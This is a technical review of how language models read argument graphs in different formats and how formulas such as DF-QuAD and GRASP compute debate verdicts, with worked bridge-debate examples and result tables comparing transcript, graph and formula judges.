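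| Model | Variation across syntaxes (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 5.98 |
| Qwen 7B | 5.86 |
| G1 3B | 9.69 |
| G1 7B | 10.51 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 5.41 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 3.45 |

G1 did best on the format it was trained on, and most of the variation in its scores came from PyG. The largest model scored 88% with every syntax except PyG. Size seems to help, but the gpt-oss models also come from a different developer.

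*Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) confirms that the specialist model, G1 7B, is brittle. Renumbering the nodes and shuffling the links lowered its score by 15 percentage points. Using long hexadecimal codes as labels badly hurt both G1 7B and a model designed to handle graphs, so replacing meaningful labels with random strings to make them neutral can itself reduce performance.

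In *Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference*, Podstawski (2026) trained three small models on adjacency lists and on edge lists, and had them estimate graph properties such as density. The models did better with adjacency lists in every condition, and the gap grew on larger graphs. Both formats held the same information, so this is good evidence that listing each node's neighbors together helps small models.

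### Why distance in the text can weaken a link

*Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for these effects. The explanation starts with attention, the calculation that determines how much each token (a word or part of a word) influences the processing of another. The model represents each token with vectors, and two tokens have a high attention score if their vectors point in similar directions.

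Many models keep track of word order by rotating these vectors. The rotation grows with the token's position, and different parts of the vector turn at different speeds. Two neighbouring tokens receive almost the same rotation, so they stay aligned. As the distance grows, the fast-turning parts fall out of line first and the slower ones follow. If the original match is spread evenly over the parts, the share of the score that survives at a distance of δ tokens is roughly:

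```
share kept ≈ 1 − (ln δ + 0.577) / ln b
```

Here *b* is the model constant that sets the slowest rotation, and the formula holds when δ is much larger than 1 and much smaller than *b*. With *b* at 10,000, about 44% of the score remains at a distance of 100 tokens and 19% at 1,000. Each doubling of the distance lowers this share by about 7.5 percentage points. The drop is smaller in models with a larger *b*.

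This loss can be linked to the shape of the graph. Writing a graph as text puts its nodes in a line, and usually no order keeps all linked nodes next to each other. A graph's bandwidth is the length of its longest link, counted in nodes, in the order that makes this length as short as possible. The bridge graph has a bandwidth of 1, because the order *s*, *r*, *a*, *c* places every linked pair side by side. If 12 arguments all bore directly on the root claim, the bandwidth would be 6, with the root claim in the middle. Putting the root claim first, as most people would, stretches the longest link to 12.

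The distance in tokens is roughly the distance in nodes times the length of each node's text, so doubling the length of every argument reduces attention as much as doubling the bandwidth. If each of the 12 arguments in the example is 40 tokens long, the longest link spans at least 240 tokens, and text length accounts for about twice as much of the lost attention as the graph's shape.

The formula covers only the effect of position, and a strong match in content can outweigh that effect. To test whether wrong answers are associated with weak attention, Loveland and colleagues gave a small Qwen model a list of nodes with their categories and neighbours, and asked for the most common category among one node's neighbours. At similar distances, the neighbours ranked lower in the model's attention when it answered wrongly. This is only a correlation, since a hard question could cause both the weak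 attention and the wrong answer.

The proposed remedy, Graph-aligned Language Attention (GaLA), is a better test of the cause. It adds a bonus to the attention score between two nodes' tokens. Directly linked nodes get the largest bonus, nodes two links apart get half as much, and so on. The model's weights stay fixed, and a short calibration sets how strongly the bonus applies in each part of the model.

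On the category task, GaLA raised the 3-billion-parameter Ministral model by 18.6 points on one citation network, from 69.3% to 87.9%. When models had to classify real papers from their text and citations, the largest gain was 5.0 points. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model never gained more than 2 points on either kind of task, and Ministral did slightly worse on two of the three sets of papers. Reordering the nodes had uneven effects on the category task. On the first citation network, replacing a random order with one that keeps neighbours closer raised the small Qwen model from 82.9% to 83.3% but lowered Ministral from 71.3% to 69.3%. On another network, the same change raised the small Qwen model from 74.5% to 80.3%, and GaLA then added at most 2.8 points.

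GaLA would need changes before it could help a debate judge. Its bonus depends only on distance, so an attacker and a supporter at the same distance get the same bonus, and the judge must still tell which is which. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies don't usually give to outside users.

Vajda (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs*, restarts the position count for each node and trains the model to use the graph's links in its attention, which removes the effect of node order. In a retrieval test, the modified model's accuracy stayed flat as the input grew from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, while the accuracy of an identically trained model given ordinary text collapsed. Both started from a model with only 1 billion parameters.

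### Seven formats with stronger models

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) reports more reassuring results. It tests six general models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, on 125 questions about facts from Wikidata. Each fact links two things, such as a university and its country, by a named relation. The models read the facts as plain sentences, as a table, and in five technical notations (Turtle, N-Triples, Cypher, JSON-LD and RDF/XML).

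On a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the correct answer, five formats scored between 0.580 and 0.589, JSON-LD scored 0.503, and RDF/XML scored 0.495. The last two gave relations only as Wikidata codes, such as P17 for "country", while the other five included readable names. On questions that needed a single fact, the gap between the best and worst formats was 0.234 across all seven but 0.021 across the five with names. Length made little difference. N-Triples used almost four times as many tokens as plain sentences and scored about as well.

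The missing names probably explain most of the gap, but Canedo did not test JSON-LD with readable names or plain sentences with codes, so syntax may also have contributed. On questions that needed three facts in a chain, the gap shrank to 0.036. Those questions came from a different, harder collection, so the smaller gap may not be due to the longer chain.

The order of the facts had no measurable effect. Grouping the needed facts together instead of scattering them changed the score by 0.006, and the result was similar with 200 facts instead of 50. G1, by contrast, did worse on shuffled lists. The results probably differ because the models tested here are stronger and have no special training on one format. *SLASH the Sink* (2026) also describes language models as robust to the order of links, although its method keeps links from the same node together.

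Format could affect the reasons a model gives even when it didn't affect the answer. Turtle had the highest answer score of the seven formats but the least accurate citations. About 80% of its citations matched facts in the prompt, compared with 90% for plain sentences. A debate judge with this problem could reach the right verdict while citing an attack that isn't in the graph.

### Working out which arguments survive

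A model using an argument graph has to follow chains of attacks as well as read each link correctly. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, tested whether models could work out the result of such a chain. The graphs had 6 to 25 numbered arguments, without text, supports or base scores. Each graph was written in JSON or in one of two graph notations, GraphML and DOT, chosen at random.

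The main task was to find the grounded labelling, which accepts only arguments that the attacks force a reader to accept. The procedure is mechanical:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and leave the rest undecided.

Given only the attacks in the bridge debate, the procedure accepts *c*, rejects *a* and then accepts *r*. Two arguments that attack only each other would both stay undecided.

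Models given step-by-step instructions but no special training often failed to find exactly the right set of accepted arguments. GPT-4o succeeded on 54% of graphs and Llama 3 8B on 18%, where one wrong argument made the whole answer wrong. A small Qwen model reached 97% after training on 60,000 examples with worked explanations. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current general models may do much better.

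The explanations mattered most on graphs larger than those in training. Li and colleagues tested the models on 26 to 35 arguments, after training with different amounts of explanation:

| What the training examples contained | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 68% | 58% |
| Result of each step, without the reason | 72% | 66% |
| Reason and result for each step | 85% | 80% |

An example with reasons would show that *a* is rejected because *c* attacks it and *c* is accepted. The reasons evidently helped the models learn the procedure, since models trained on answers alone did worse on graphs of unfamiliar sizes. Showing a vision model a picture of the graph made almost no difference.

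The models' mistakes included inventing attacks, dropping a label they had already assigned, and stopping too early. In a debate, a judge that stops early could count the load test as an attack on the root claim but miss the first debater's reply to the test. A judge trained on this task might make fewer such mistakes, but it would also learn to accept any argument that nobody attacks, however weak.

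### How far the findings carry over to debates

Argument graphs have fewer nodes than most of these test graphs, which makes links easier to find, but each node may hold a sentence or a whole paragraph. By the attention formula, long texts weaken links even in a small graph. However, the texts also contain clues about the links. "The test skipped the cracked supports" is about the load test, so a model could connect the two even if it misread the list of links. GaLA's smaller gains on real papers fit this, since the papers' text already helped the model classify them.

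There is less evidence on how well models read the sign of a link, which marks it as an attack or a support. Most of these experiments use links that are either present or absent, and the graphs of Li and colleagues contain only attacks. None of them shows how often a model confuses an attack with a support or loses track of a chain that contains both.

Stronger models seem less sensitive to format. But debate experiments often use weak judges on purpose, and small models are the most likely to make mistakes when a list is shuffled or the notation is unfamiliar.

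### Controls for a fair test of judges

Han and colleagues list what their graph-reading judge received, but they do not describe how they wrote the graph or compare formats. A test that uses one format cannot separate the value of the links from the effect of the format. If a transcript judge scored 75%, and a graph-reading judge scored 72% with an edge list and 78% with an indented tree, the graph-reading judge would do better than the transcript judge only with the tree.

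To make the test fair, researchers could write every graph in several formats, such as an adjacency list, an indented tree and plain sentences, and report the result for each. They could instead pick the best format using a separate set of debates, provided they put the same effort into the prompt for the judge that reads transcripts.

Researchers should shuffle the order in which the arguments and links are listed several times, without changing the graph. In an indented tree, only branches under the same argument can change places. The condition that shows only the argument texts needs the same shuffled orders, because the shuffling test by Sanayei and colleagues suggested that the original order hints at the links.

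Node labels should be short and random, such as single letters reassigned for each debate. Labels such as "Pro1" and "Con1" reveal the sides, and numbers in speaking order reveal who spoke last. *GRAIN* (2026) tests models' sensitivity to such choices by giving the same graph different node names and setting the task in different stories. Given the results with Wikidata codes, however, it makes sense to write the links in full, as "attacks" and "supports".

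The graph and transcript judges also need matching instructions. Canedo retracted an early finding that graph facts made answers worse on harder questions, because only the models given the facts had been told to use nothing else. A debate experiment could make the same mistake by telling the graph judge to rely only on the graph while letting the transcript judge use its own knowledge.

Researchers can also check whether the judge read the graph by asking it, before or after the verdict, which arguments attack *a*, or whether *c* helps or hurts the root claim. A program can mark the answers. If the judge answers correctly but its verdicts are no better, the links themselves may be of little use. If it answers incorrectly, the format may be the problem.

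Testing all these variations is feasible. Three formats, five orders and two sets of labels make 30 versions of each graph, or 6,000 verdicts for 200 debates, compared with more than 1.5 million model runs by Herbst and colleagues. The 30 verdicts on one debate are not independent, so the statistical analysis should use the debate as its unit. The share of debates in which the verdict changes between versions is still worth reporting, because every such change comes from how the graph is written and not from the arguments.

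## Computing the verdict from the graph with a formula

A formula can turn an argument graph into a verdict without a model rereading the arguments. The same graph always gives the same result, and a person can trace it back to particular arguments. But in the experiments so far, the arguments' base scores have mattered more than the formula that combines them.

### DF-QuAD on the bridge debate

DF-QuAD starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, which keep their base scores, and works towards the root claim. For every other argument *x*, it first combines the strengths of the attackers into one number and those of the supporters into another:

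```
v_a = 1 − product of (1 − σ) over the attackers of x     (0 if there are none)
v_s = 1 − product of (1 − σ) over the supporters of x    (0 if there are none)
```

As before, τ is an argument's base score and σ its final strength. Two attackers of strength 0.5 combine to 0.75, and no number of attackers can take the total above 1. The formula then moves the base score up or down:

```
if v_s ≥ v_a:   σ(x) = τ(x) + (1 − τ(x)) × (v_s − v_a)
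if v_a > v_s:   σ(x) = τ(x) − τ(x) × (v_a − v_s)
```

If support is 0.3 stronger than attack, for example, *x* moves 30% of the way from its base score to 1. If attack is 0.3 stronger, *x* moves 30% of the way to 0. In the bridge debate, this gives:

```
σ(s) = 0.8
σ(c) = 0.6
σ(a) = 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.28
σ(r) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.28) = 0.76
```

With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict is that the bridge is unsafe. Without *c*, the load test would keep its strength of 0.7 and *r* would reach only 0.55.

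"DF" stands for "discontinuity-free", because under the older QuAD formula a tiny change in the arguments can cause a sudden jump in strength. Suppose the report of cracks is the only argument about the bridge. Both formulas then give *r* a strength of 0.9. If someone adds an attack with a strength of 0.01, QuAD switches to averaging and *r* drops to 0.70. Under DF-QuAD it drops only to 0.895.

### What the calculation leaves out

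DF-QuAD uses only the links and the base scores, so any mistake in them affects its calculation of the verdict. Wrong links can affect the result more than wrong scores. If the score for the report of cracks fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the strength of *r* would still be just above 0.5. But if *c* pointed at *r* instead of *a*, the combined attack on *r* would be 0.88, which would lower the strength of *r* to 0.46 and change the verdict to "safe".

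Duplicates also distort the result. With two copies of *c* in the graph, *a* would fall to 0.11 and *r* would rise from 0.76 to 0.84.

Another problem is that long debates can push *r* toward a tie. One supporter scored 0.8 and one attacker scored 0.6 give an *r* of 0.6. With five of each, both totals are close to 1 and *r* falls to 0.505. Raising a single attacker from 0.6 to 0.99 would then reverse the verdict. Extreme scores therefore have a large influence, which is worrying because models tend to score most arguments highly.

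The formula also treats every supporter as a separate reason. Suppose the case against the bridge needs two premises, that the supports are cracked and that the bridge depends on them. If the opponent refutes one, the other is no longer a reason against the bridge, but DF-QuAD still counts it in full.

The formula does have one useful guarantee. Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the base score of an argument for the root claim never lowers the claim's strength, and that raising the score of an argument against it never increases that strength. A person can therefore contest a verdict by correcting a score, whereas a language-model judge might ignore the same correction. In one of their examples, a user notices a fallacy in an attacking argument and cuts its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which correctly changes the verdict from false to true.

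### One model arguing both sides

Freedman and colleagues presented a method called argumentative LLMs at the AAAI conference in 2025. It builds a graph from a claim alone. A model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, and may decline if it has no convincing argument. The same model then rates how compelling each argument is, from 0% to 100%, and these ratings become the base scores. In a deeper version, the model also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of the two arguments, which makes seven nodes including the claim. DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, and the verdict is "true" if it is above 0.5.

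One model writes both sides, so there are no opponents with an incentive to expose each other's mistakes, and there is no debate transcript to judge. The experiment tests whether a formula can usefully combine a model's own reasons for and against a claim.

The researchers used three sets of 500 claims, and half the claims in each set were true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. The seven main models were Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, all much less capable than current models. The table shows their average accuracy.

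| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question: true or false? | 72.4% | 66.4% | 60.4% |
| Model's stated confidence in the claim | 72.4% | 65.4% | 59.1% |
| Chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) | 74.3% | 67.7% | 62.3% |
| DF-QuAD, claim starts at 0.5, two arguments | 66.6% | 59.6% | 55.1% |
| DF-QuAD, claim starts at 0.5, six arguments | 67.4% | 61.4% | 55.9% |
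| DF-QuAD, model scores the claim, two arguments | 73.6% | 66.1% | 58.1% |
| DF-QuAD, model scores the claim, six arguments | 72.9% | 65.3% | 58.0% |

When the claim starts at 0.5, the formula does clearly worse than asking the model directly. With only two arguments, the formula picks the side with the higher score. Any reasonable formula would do the same, and an alternative called the quadratic energy model gave identical accuracy for every language model in this setting. The lower accuracy must therefore come from the arguments or their scores.

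Accuracy recovers when the model also scores the claim itself, but the verdict then depends partly on the model's direct opinion again. If the model gives a claim 0.8, the attack has to exceed the support by at least 0.375 to change the verdict. The row for stated confidence gives the accuracy of that opinion alone, using almost the same prompt without any arguments. Adding two arguments and DF-QuAD improved accuracy very little on average. Accuracy rose by about one point on TruthfulClaim and slightly less on StrategyClaim, and fell by one point on MedClaim.

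Some models did benefit from the formula. Mixtral scored 81% on TruthfulClaim with two arguments and its own score for the claim, compared with 77% for a direct question. But GPT-4o, a stronger model, did worse with the formula. The researchers tested it only on MedClaim, where it scored 85% with a direct question, 83% with two arguments and its own score for the claim, and 74% when the claim started at 0.5.

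The choice of prompts may have somewhat lowered the results for claims that start at 0.5. In a pilot with two models, the prompts the researchers adopted were the best when the model scored the claim, but when the claim started at 0.5 they gave 61.3%, while another combination gave 63.8%.

Qnt-Arg, the formula-based method of Han and colleagues, also takes the root claim's starting strength from a model's estimate, so its accuracy needs the same scrutiny. Later studies use Brier scores to address the separate question of whether the final strengths work as probabilities.

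### Combining graphs from several models

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing a formula with a judge. Small models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families each write a tree of arguments about a claim. The method merges the trees, GPT-4o mini assigns the base scores, and DF-QuAD computes the verdict. For comparison, pairs of the small models also debate each claim for three rounds, and GPT-4o mini reads the transcript and gives the verdict. The claims come from the same three collections that Freedman and colleagues used.

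| Source of the verdict | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini without any arguments | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o mini reading debate transcripts | 74.0% | 68.9% | 60.7% |
| DF-QuAD, trees from two models, GPT-4o mini also scores the claim | 81.5% | 79.7% | 71.1% |
| DF-QuAD, trees from three models, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |

The transcript figures are averages over twelve ways of assigning models to roles. The two-model figures are averages over the three possible pairs and use the deeper trees, while the three-model figures use the shallower trees. For DF-QuAD, Ng and colleagues report the result from the better of two ways of merging the trees.

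The formula beat the transcript judge by 7 to 11 points when GPT-4o mini also scored the claim. But that score is the model's opinion before it considers any argument. When the claim started at 0.5 instead, the formula and the transcript judge were about equally accurate. Across all the settings Ng and colleagues tested, letting GPT-4o mini score the claim raised accuracy by 13 points on average, far more than any other choice.

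The transcript judge also did worse than the same model working alone, so much of the formula's lead comes from debates that misled the judge. With Llama and Phi debating, accuracy on TruthfulClaim ranged from 59.4% to 84.2%, depending on which model defended the correct answer and which spoke first. In real use, nobody would know in advance which side was correct, so nobody could assign the better debater to it.

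The comparison is also hard to interpret because only the debaters had to argue assigned sides, including the false one. The models that wrote trees could choose how many arguments to give and whether each was for or against the claim. A model that believed a claim could write three arguments for it and none against, so the graph partly reflected the models' own verdicts. A fair comparison would build the graph from the same debates that the judge reads.

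Merging similar arguments, which should prevent double counting, lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average. Perhaps two models independently giving the same reason is some evidence that the reason is good. Scoring the arguments one at a time for the formula also used about eight times as many GPT-4o mini input tokens as judging a debate, even with shallow trees.

In *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026) apply a similar method to claims about future events. They merge similar arguments from different models and take the average or maximum of their base scores. Some versions also give the models summaries of news articles. News raised the performance of one model, Gemma 2, from 68% to 81% on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, but made the same setup slightly worse on questions from Good Judgment Open.

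Merging graphs had mixed results too. The merged graph often beat the weaker of the two models, and sometimes both. But in one setting on Good Judgment Open, it scored 43%, while Llama 3 alone scored 63% and Mixtral alone 56%. Gorur and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers of the graphs often contain irrelevant arguments.

### GRASP: agreement between judges

Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) use a formula in *GRASP* for a different purpose. They want different judge models to rank the arguments in a debate in the same order. A judge scores every ordered pair of arguments from 0 to 1 by how strongly the first attacks the second, but never ranks the whole debate. These scores form a table *W*, where *W_ij* is the strength of argument *i*'s attack on argument *j*.

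The formula also credits an argument when something attacks its attackers. It measures this defence by multiplying the strengths of the two attacks and adding up the results over all such pairs, which amounts to multiplying the table by itself. Every argument starts with a strength *s* of 1, and the formula updates all the strengths repeatedly until they settle:

```
attack on j   = sum over i of W_ij × s_i
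defence of j  = sum over k of D_kj × s_k,   where D = W × W

new s_j = (1 − γ) × s_j + γ × (1 + β × defence of j) / (1 + α × attack on j)
```

In the experiments, the weight on attack, α, is 1 and the weight on defence, β, is 0.6. A third constant, γ, set to 0.9, makes each update slightly smaller to keep the process stable.

Suppose a judge scores the attack from *a* on *r* at 0.7, the attack from *c* on *a* at 0.6, and every other pair at 0. Nothing attacks *s* or *c*, so they stay at 1. The load test, *a*, falls to 0.63, and *r* settles at 0.87, compared with 0.59 if *c* were absent. The report of cracks, *s*, has no effect on *r*, because the judge scores only attacks and the formula has no term for support.

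Misra and colleagues prove that the strengths settle on a single solution if α and β are small enough. The limit on α is one quarter divided by the largest total attack on any argument. In one of their debates, an argument has ten attackers with an average strength of 0.6, so α would have to be about 0.04 or less. The experiments are therefore well outside the range the proof covers. In separate tests on small artificial graphs and random ones, the strengths settled every time.

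The debates covered 50 motions, such as whether to break up technology monopolies. In one set of debates, language models independently wrote 40 arguments per motion. In the other, a model argued both sides in turn, producing 20 arguments per debate. The six judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-V2-Flash.

The main measure is Kendall's tau, the share of argument pairs that two judges rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The table also shows how many arguments appeared in both judges' top three.

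| Method | Tau, independent arguments | Tau, arguments in turn | Shared top three, independent | Shared top three, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge ranks the arguments directly | 0.34 | 0.31 | 39% | 41% |
| Same, with the structural criterion explained | 0.39 | 0.06 | 21% | 25% |
| GRASP | 0.62 | 0.63 | 51% | 49% |

With GRASP, two judges disagreed about the order of 19% of argument pairs, compared with about a third when they ranked the arguments directly. Agreement improved less at the top of the ranking, where the judges still shared only about half of their top three.

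Under the structural criterion, judges were supposed to rank an argument higher if other arguments answered its attackers, and to ignore truth and style. This slightly increased agreement on independent arguments but nearly eliminated it when the arguments came in turn. To follow the instruction, a judge must work out all the attacks before ranking anything, which models do poorly. Some of the output may also have been faulty, since DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 3,597 swaps from the consensus ranking of the independent arguments, and two orderings of 40 arguments can differ by at most 780.

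### Why agreement is not accuracy

High agreement between judges shows that a method gives stable results, which is useful, but those results can still be wrong. For example, judges could agree perfectly by ranking arguments by length. The motions in this experiment have no answer key, and the method ranks arguments without determining which side is right.

Much of the gain may come from averaging. In a debate with 20 arguments, each argument's position depends on 19 attack scores, so random errors partly cancel out, whereas a direct ranking comes from a single response. Misra and colleagues did not test judges that compared the quality of arguments in pairs. Such a test would show whether the attack structure matters or whether many small judgments are just more stable than one large one.

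The formula also uses quite simple structure. GRASP's rankings had a correlation of about −0.96 with the total attack on each argument, so they were close to a list of the arguments from least to most attacked. For direct rankings, the correlation was near zero.

An argument may attract few attacks because it is strong or because it is irrelevant. In a debate on giving young people's votes more weight, one argument was that blockchain voting platforms could handle the different weights securely. This is hard to contradict but has almost no bearing on whether young people's votes should count for more. All six judges placed it in the top three under GRASP, but between 17th and 39th when they ranked the 40 arguments directly.

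The attack scores are informative. On debate pages where human editors had paired each point with a counterpoint, the judges gave the paired counterpoint an average attack score of 0.76, compared with 0.38 for other arguments. But the paired counterpoint had the highest attack score against its point only 23% of the time.

Misra and colleagues also tested whether the method could predict which side people found more convincing in 5,717 online debates. They added up the scores of each side's arguments and predicted that the side with the higher total would win. These predictions were right 49.3% of the time, and the difference in scores had a correlation of −0.009 with the margin of victory. Always choosing the side against the motion would have been right about 59% of the time in the full collection. An older and much smaller model, RoBERTa, supplied the attack scores for this test, so the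 result is weaker evidence about graphs built by the six judges. Adding up scores also favours whichever side makes more arguments.

The researchers present the scores' failure to predict persuasion as evidence that a well-defended argument differs from a convincing one. They may be right, but this doesn't show that the scores measure something more valuable than persuasiveness.

### Learning the formula from outcomes

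Researchers can fit the formula to the results of past debates instead of fixing it in advance. An early attempt, *Automatic Debate Evaluation with Argumentation Semantics and Natural Language Argument Graph Networks* (Ruiz-Dolz, Heras and Garcia, 2023), combines formal argumentation with neural networks to predict the winning side in professional debates.

In *Learnable Multi-Attribute Gradual Semantics for Predicting Persuasion in Argumentative Debates*, Pireaud, David and colleagues keep an explicit formula and learn its weights. Their 600 debates come from an earlier study in which each participant was either a person or GPT-4. The people rated their agreement with the topic before and after the debate. Mistral Large split the transcripts into statements and identified the links between them. Language models then rated each statement on ten qualities, such as clarity and emotional appeal,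 and each link on seven. The root claim's starting score is the participant's opinion before the debate, and the formula predicts their opinion afterwards.

The table shows accuracy on three questions: whether the participant moved between opposing, neutral and supportive positions; whether their agreement rose, fell or stayed the same; and exactly how much it changed. For methods tested in several versions, it shows the best result for each question.

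| Method | Changed position? | Direction of change | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 61.1% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Language model reading the transcript, no examples | 64.4% | 47.8% | 32.2% |
| Fixed formula | 64.4% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Learned formula | 72.2% | 50.0% | 48.9% |
| Graph neural network | 66.7% | 56.7% | 47.8% |

On the first question, a fixed formula did as well as the best language model reading the transcript, and learning the weights added about eight points. But the test set had only about 90 debates, so that gain amounts to about seven debates. Pireaud and colleagues also trained hundreds of versions of the formula, so the best version's score is probably partly luck. The learned formula had a further advantage because the language models weren't trained on these debates. The graphs were also imperfect. Mistral's agreement with experts on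 the links was 0.44 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, while two experts reached 0.61 with each other.

Training this way fits the formula to what changes people's minds, which may have little to do with who is right. Six of the ten ratings for each statement describe persuasive strategies, such as emotional appeals. In the version that best predicted changes of position, these ratings can increase a statement's strength but never reduce it.

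## Transcript, argument texts, graph and formula compared on the same debates

In November 2026, Han and colleagues published the clearest comparison so far of the four methods of reaching a verdict. The same language model answered 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates from the transcript, from a list of arguments and from an argument graph, and a formula computed verdicts from the same graph. Showing the model the graph barely changed its accuracy. The formula scored about four points higher than the model reading the transcript, but most of that lead came from another model's judgment, which the formula used as its starting point.

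No experiment from 2024 or 2025 appears to have given a judge the same debate both as a transcript and as a graph. Sanayei and colleagues came closest, but they gave the links only to their formula. In *Debatrix* (2024), a model analyses a debate speech by speech and then decides from its own prose analyses. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) uses trees to help debaters, not judges.

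### Writing the arguments speaker by speaker

The questions concern debates and discussions between people. Each input contains the full discussion, the criterion for judging it and a proposed outcome, for example that the affirmative side wins. The model has to decide whether that outcome occurred. Han and colleagues ran their main model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without extended thinking.

The proposed outcome becomes the root claim of the graph. For each speaker, DeepSeek reads the whole input together with that speaker's statements, writes one argument from the speaker's point of view, and marks it as supporting or attacking the root claim. These arguments make up the depth-1 graph. At depth 2, DeepSeek adds two arguments per speaker, one that supports a depth-1 argument of its choice and one that attacks a depth-1 argument. With *N* speakers, the graph has *N* + 1 arguments at depth 1 and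 3*N* + 1 at depth 2, counting the root claim.

The bridge debate has two speakers, so it would produce three arguments at depth 1 and seven at depth 2. The root claim would be "the first debater wins" instead of "the bridge is unsafe". One argument DeepSeek might generate for the first debater is that nobody answered the report of cracks.

DeepSeek then rates each argument and each link separately. The formula is a version of DF-QuAD that multiplies an argument's strength by the rating of its link before combining it with the others, so a sound argument counts for little if it is barely relevant to its target. In the original bridge graph, if the link from the load test to the root claim *r* were rated 0.5 and the other links 1, the attack on *r* would count for 0.14 instead of 0.28, and the final strength of *r* would rise from 0.76 to 0.83.

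The argument-texts judge and the graph-reading judge get the same stored arguments. The graph-reading judge also gets the links, both sets of ratings and the score from the second model, Perplexity Decider, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Han and colleagues do not say whether the two judges also saw the transcript. The judges may have, since another method in the same paper passes the original input to its final model. If so, the experiment measures the effect of adding the arguments and links to a transcript, not of replacing the transcript with them.

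### A lead of 15 questions

The table gives accuracy against the recorded outcome. The number of correct answers follows from the percentages.

| Input and method | Accuracy | Correct answers of 2,186 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, DeepSeek answers directly | 74.38% | 1,626 |
| Transcript, DeepSeek reasons step by step | 75.62% | 1,653 |
| Transcript, majority of five DeepSeek answers | 76.44% | 1,671 |
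| Transcript, decision model | 76.99% | 1,683 |
| Argument texts, depth 1 / depth 2 | 75.07% / 73.92% | 1,641 / 1,616 |
| Graph, depth 1 / depth 2 | 74.84% / 75.07% | 1,636 / 1,641 |
| Formula (Qnt-Arg), depth 1 / depth 2 | 78.32% / 78.41% | 1,712 / 1,714 |
| Argumentative LLM, depth 1 / depth 2 | 65.69% / 64.64% | 1,436 / 1,413 |

The graph-reading judge answered 15 more questions correctly than the transcript judge at depth 2, and 10 more at depth 1. With 2,186 questions, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 0.9 percentage points, or 20 questions, which is larger than either lead.

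Comparing the two judges question by question gives a sharper test. Because the answers are yes or no, exactly one judge is right whenever they disagree. McNemar's test uses only these disagreements to test whether one judge is right in more of them than chance would explain. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026) use it in *ARGORA* to evaluate a related system. Han and colleagues report no significance test, and readers cannot work out from the overall accuracies how often the judges disagreed.

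A lead of 15, however, would pass the usual 5% threshold only if the judges disagreed on about 50 questions or fewer (roughly 2% of the total). Judges probably disagree more often than that when their inputs differ this much. Elasky and colleagues gave judges either a full debate or only its opening speeches, two inputs with far more text in common, and the verdicts matched on 94.1% to 99.2% of questions, depending on the models. If Han and colleagues' judges agreed on 96.3% of questions, as in one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, they would disagree on about 81. The graph-reading judge would then have been right on 48 of those and wrong on 33, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about one time in eight.

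The formula's lead over the graph-reading judge is more secure. At depth 2 the formula answers 73 more questions correctly, a difference that would be significant at the 5% level even if the two methods never got the same question wrong. This assumes the questions are independent, which is not quite true. For example, 500 of them come in pairs about the same Wikipedia discussion.

### Did the links help the model?

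At depth 1, the graph-reading judge did slightly worse than the judge with only the argument texts, giving 5 fewer correct answers. At depth 2, it gave 25 more. Most of that change came from the argument-texts judge, which gave 25 fewer correct answers with the extra arguments than it had at depth 1, while the graph-reading judge gave 5 more.

One plausible explanation is that the links matter. All the depth-1 arguments bear directly on the outcome, so a reader can usually tell from the wording which side each one favours. Half of the arguments added at depth 2 attack other arguments. Without links, a model may not see which argument each of these attacks, and may count it for the wrong side.

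But the graph-reading judge also had the ratings and the decision model's score, either of which could have protected it from the same confusion. A judge that always adopted the decision model's answer would have been right 1,683 times. The graph-reading judge was right 1,641 times, so it must have replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. The transcript judge had no such help, which makes the graph-reading judge's small lead even harder to attribute to the links. Han and colleagues did not test a graph without the score or a transcript with it.

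### Where the formula's lead comes from

Han and colleagues varied the root claim's starting score and the ratings at depth 2. When they changed only the starting score, they kept the arguments the same.

| Starting score of the root claim | Ratings of arguments and links | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | DeepSeek, separate | 78.41% | 1,714 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek, separate | 75.30% | 1,646 |
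| 0.5 | DeepSeek, separate | 74.75% | 1,634 |
| Decision model | DeepSeek, one combined rating | 76.72% | 1,677 |
| 0.5 | DeepSeek, one combined rating | 72.37% | 1,582 |
| Decision model | Decision model | 76.53% | 1,673 |

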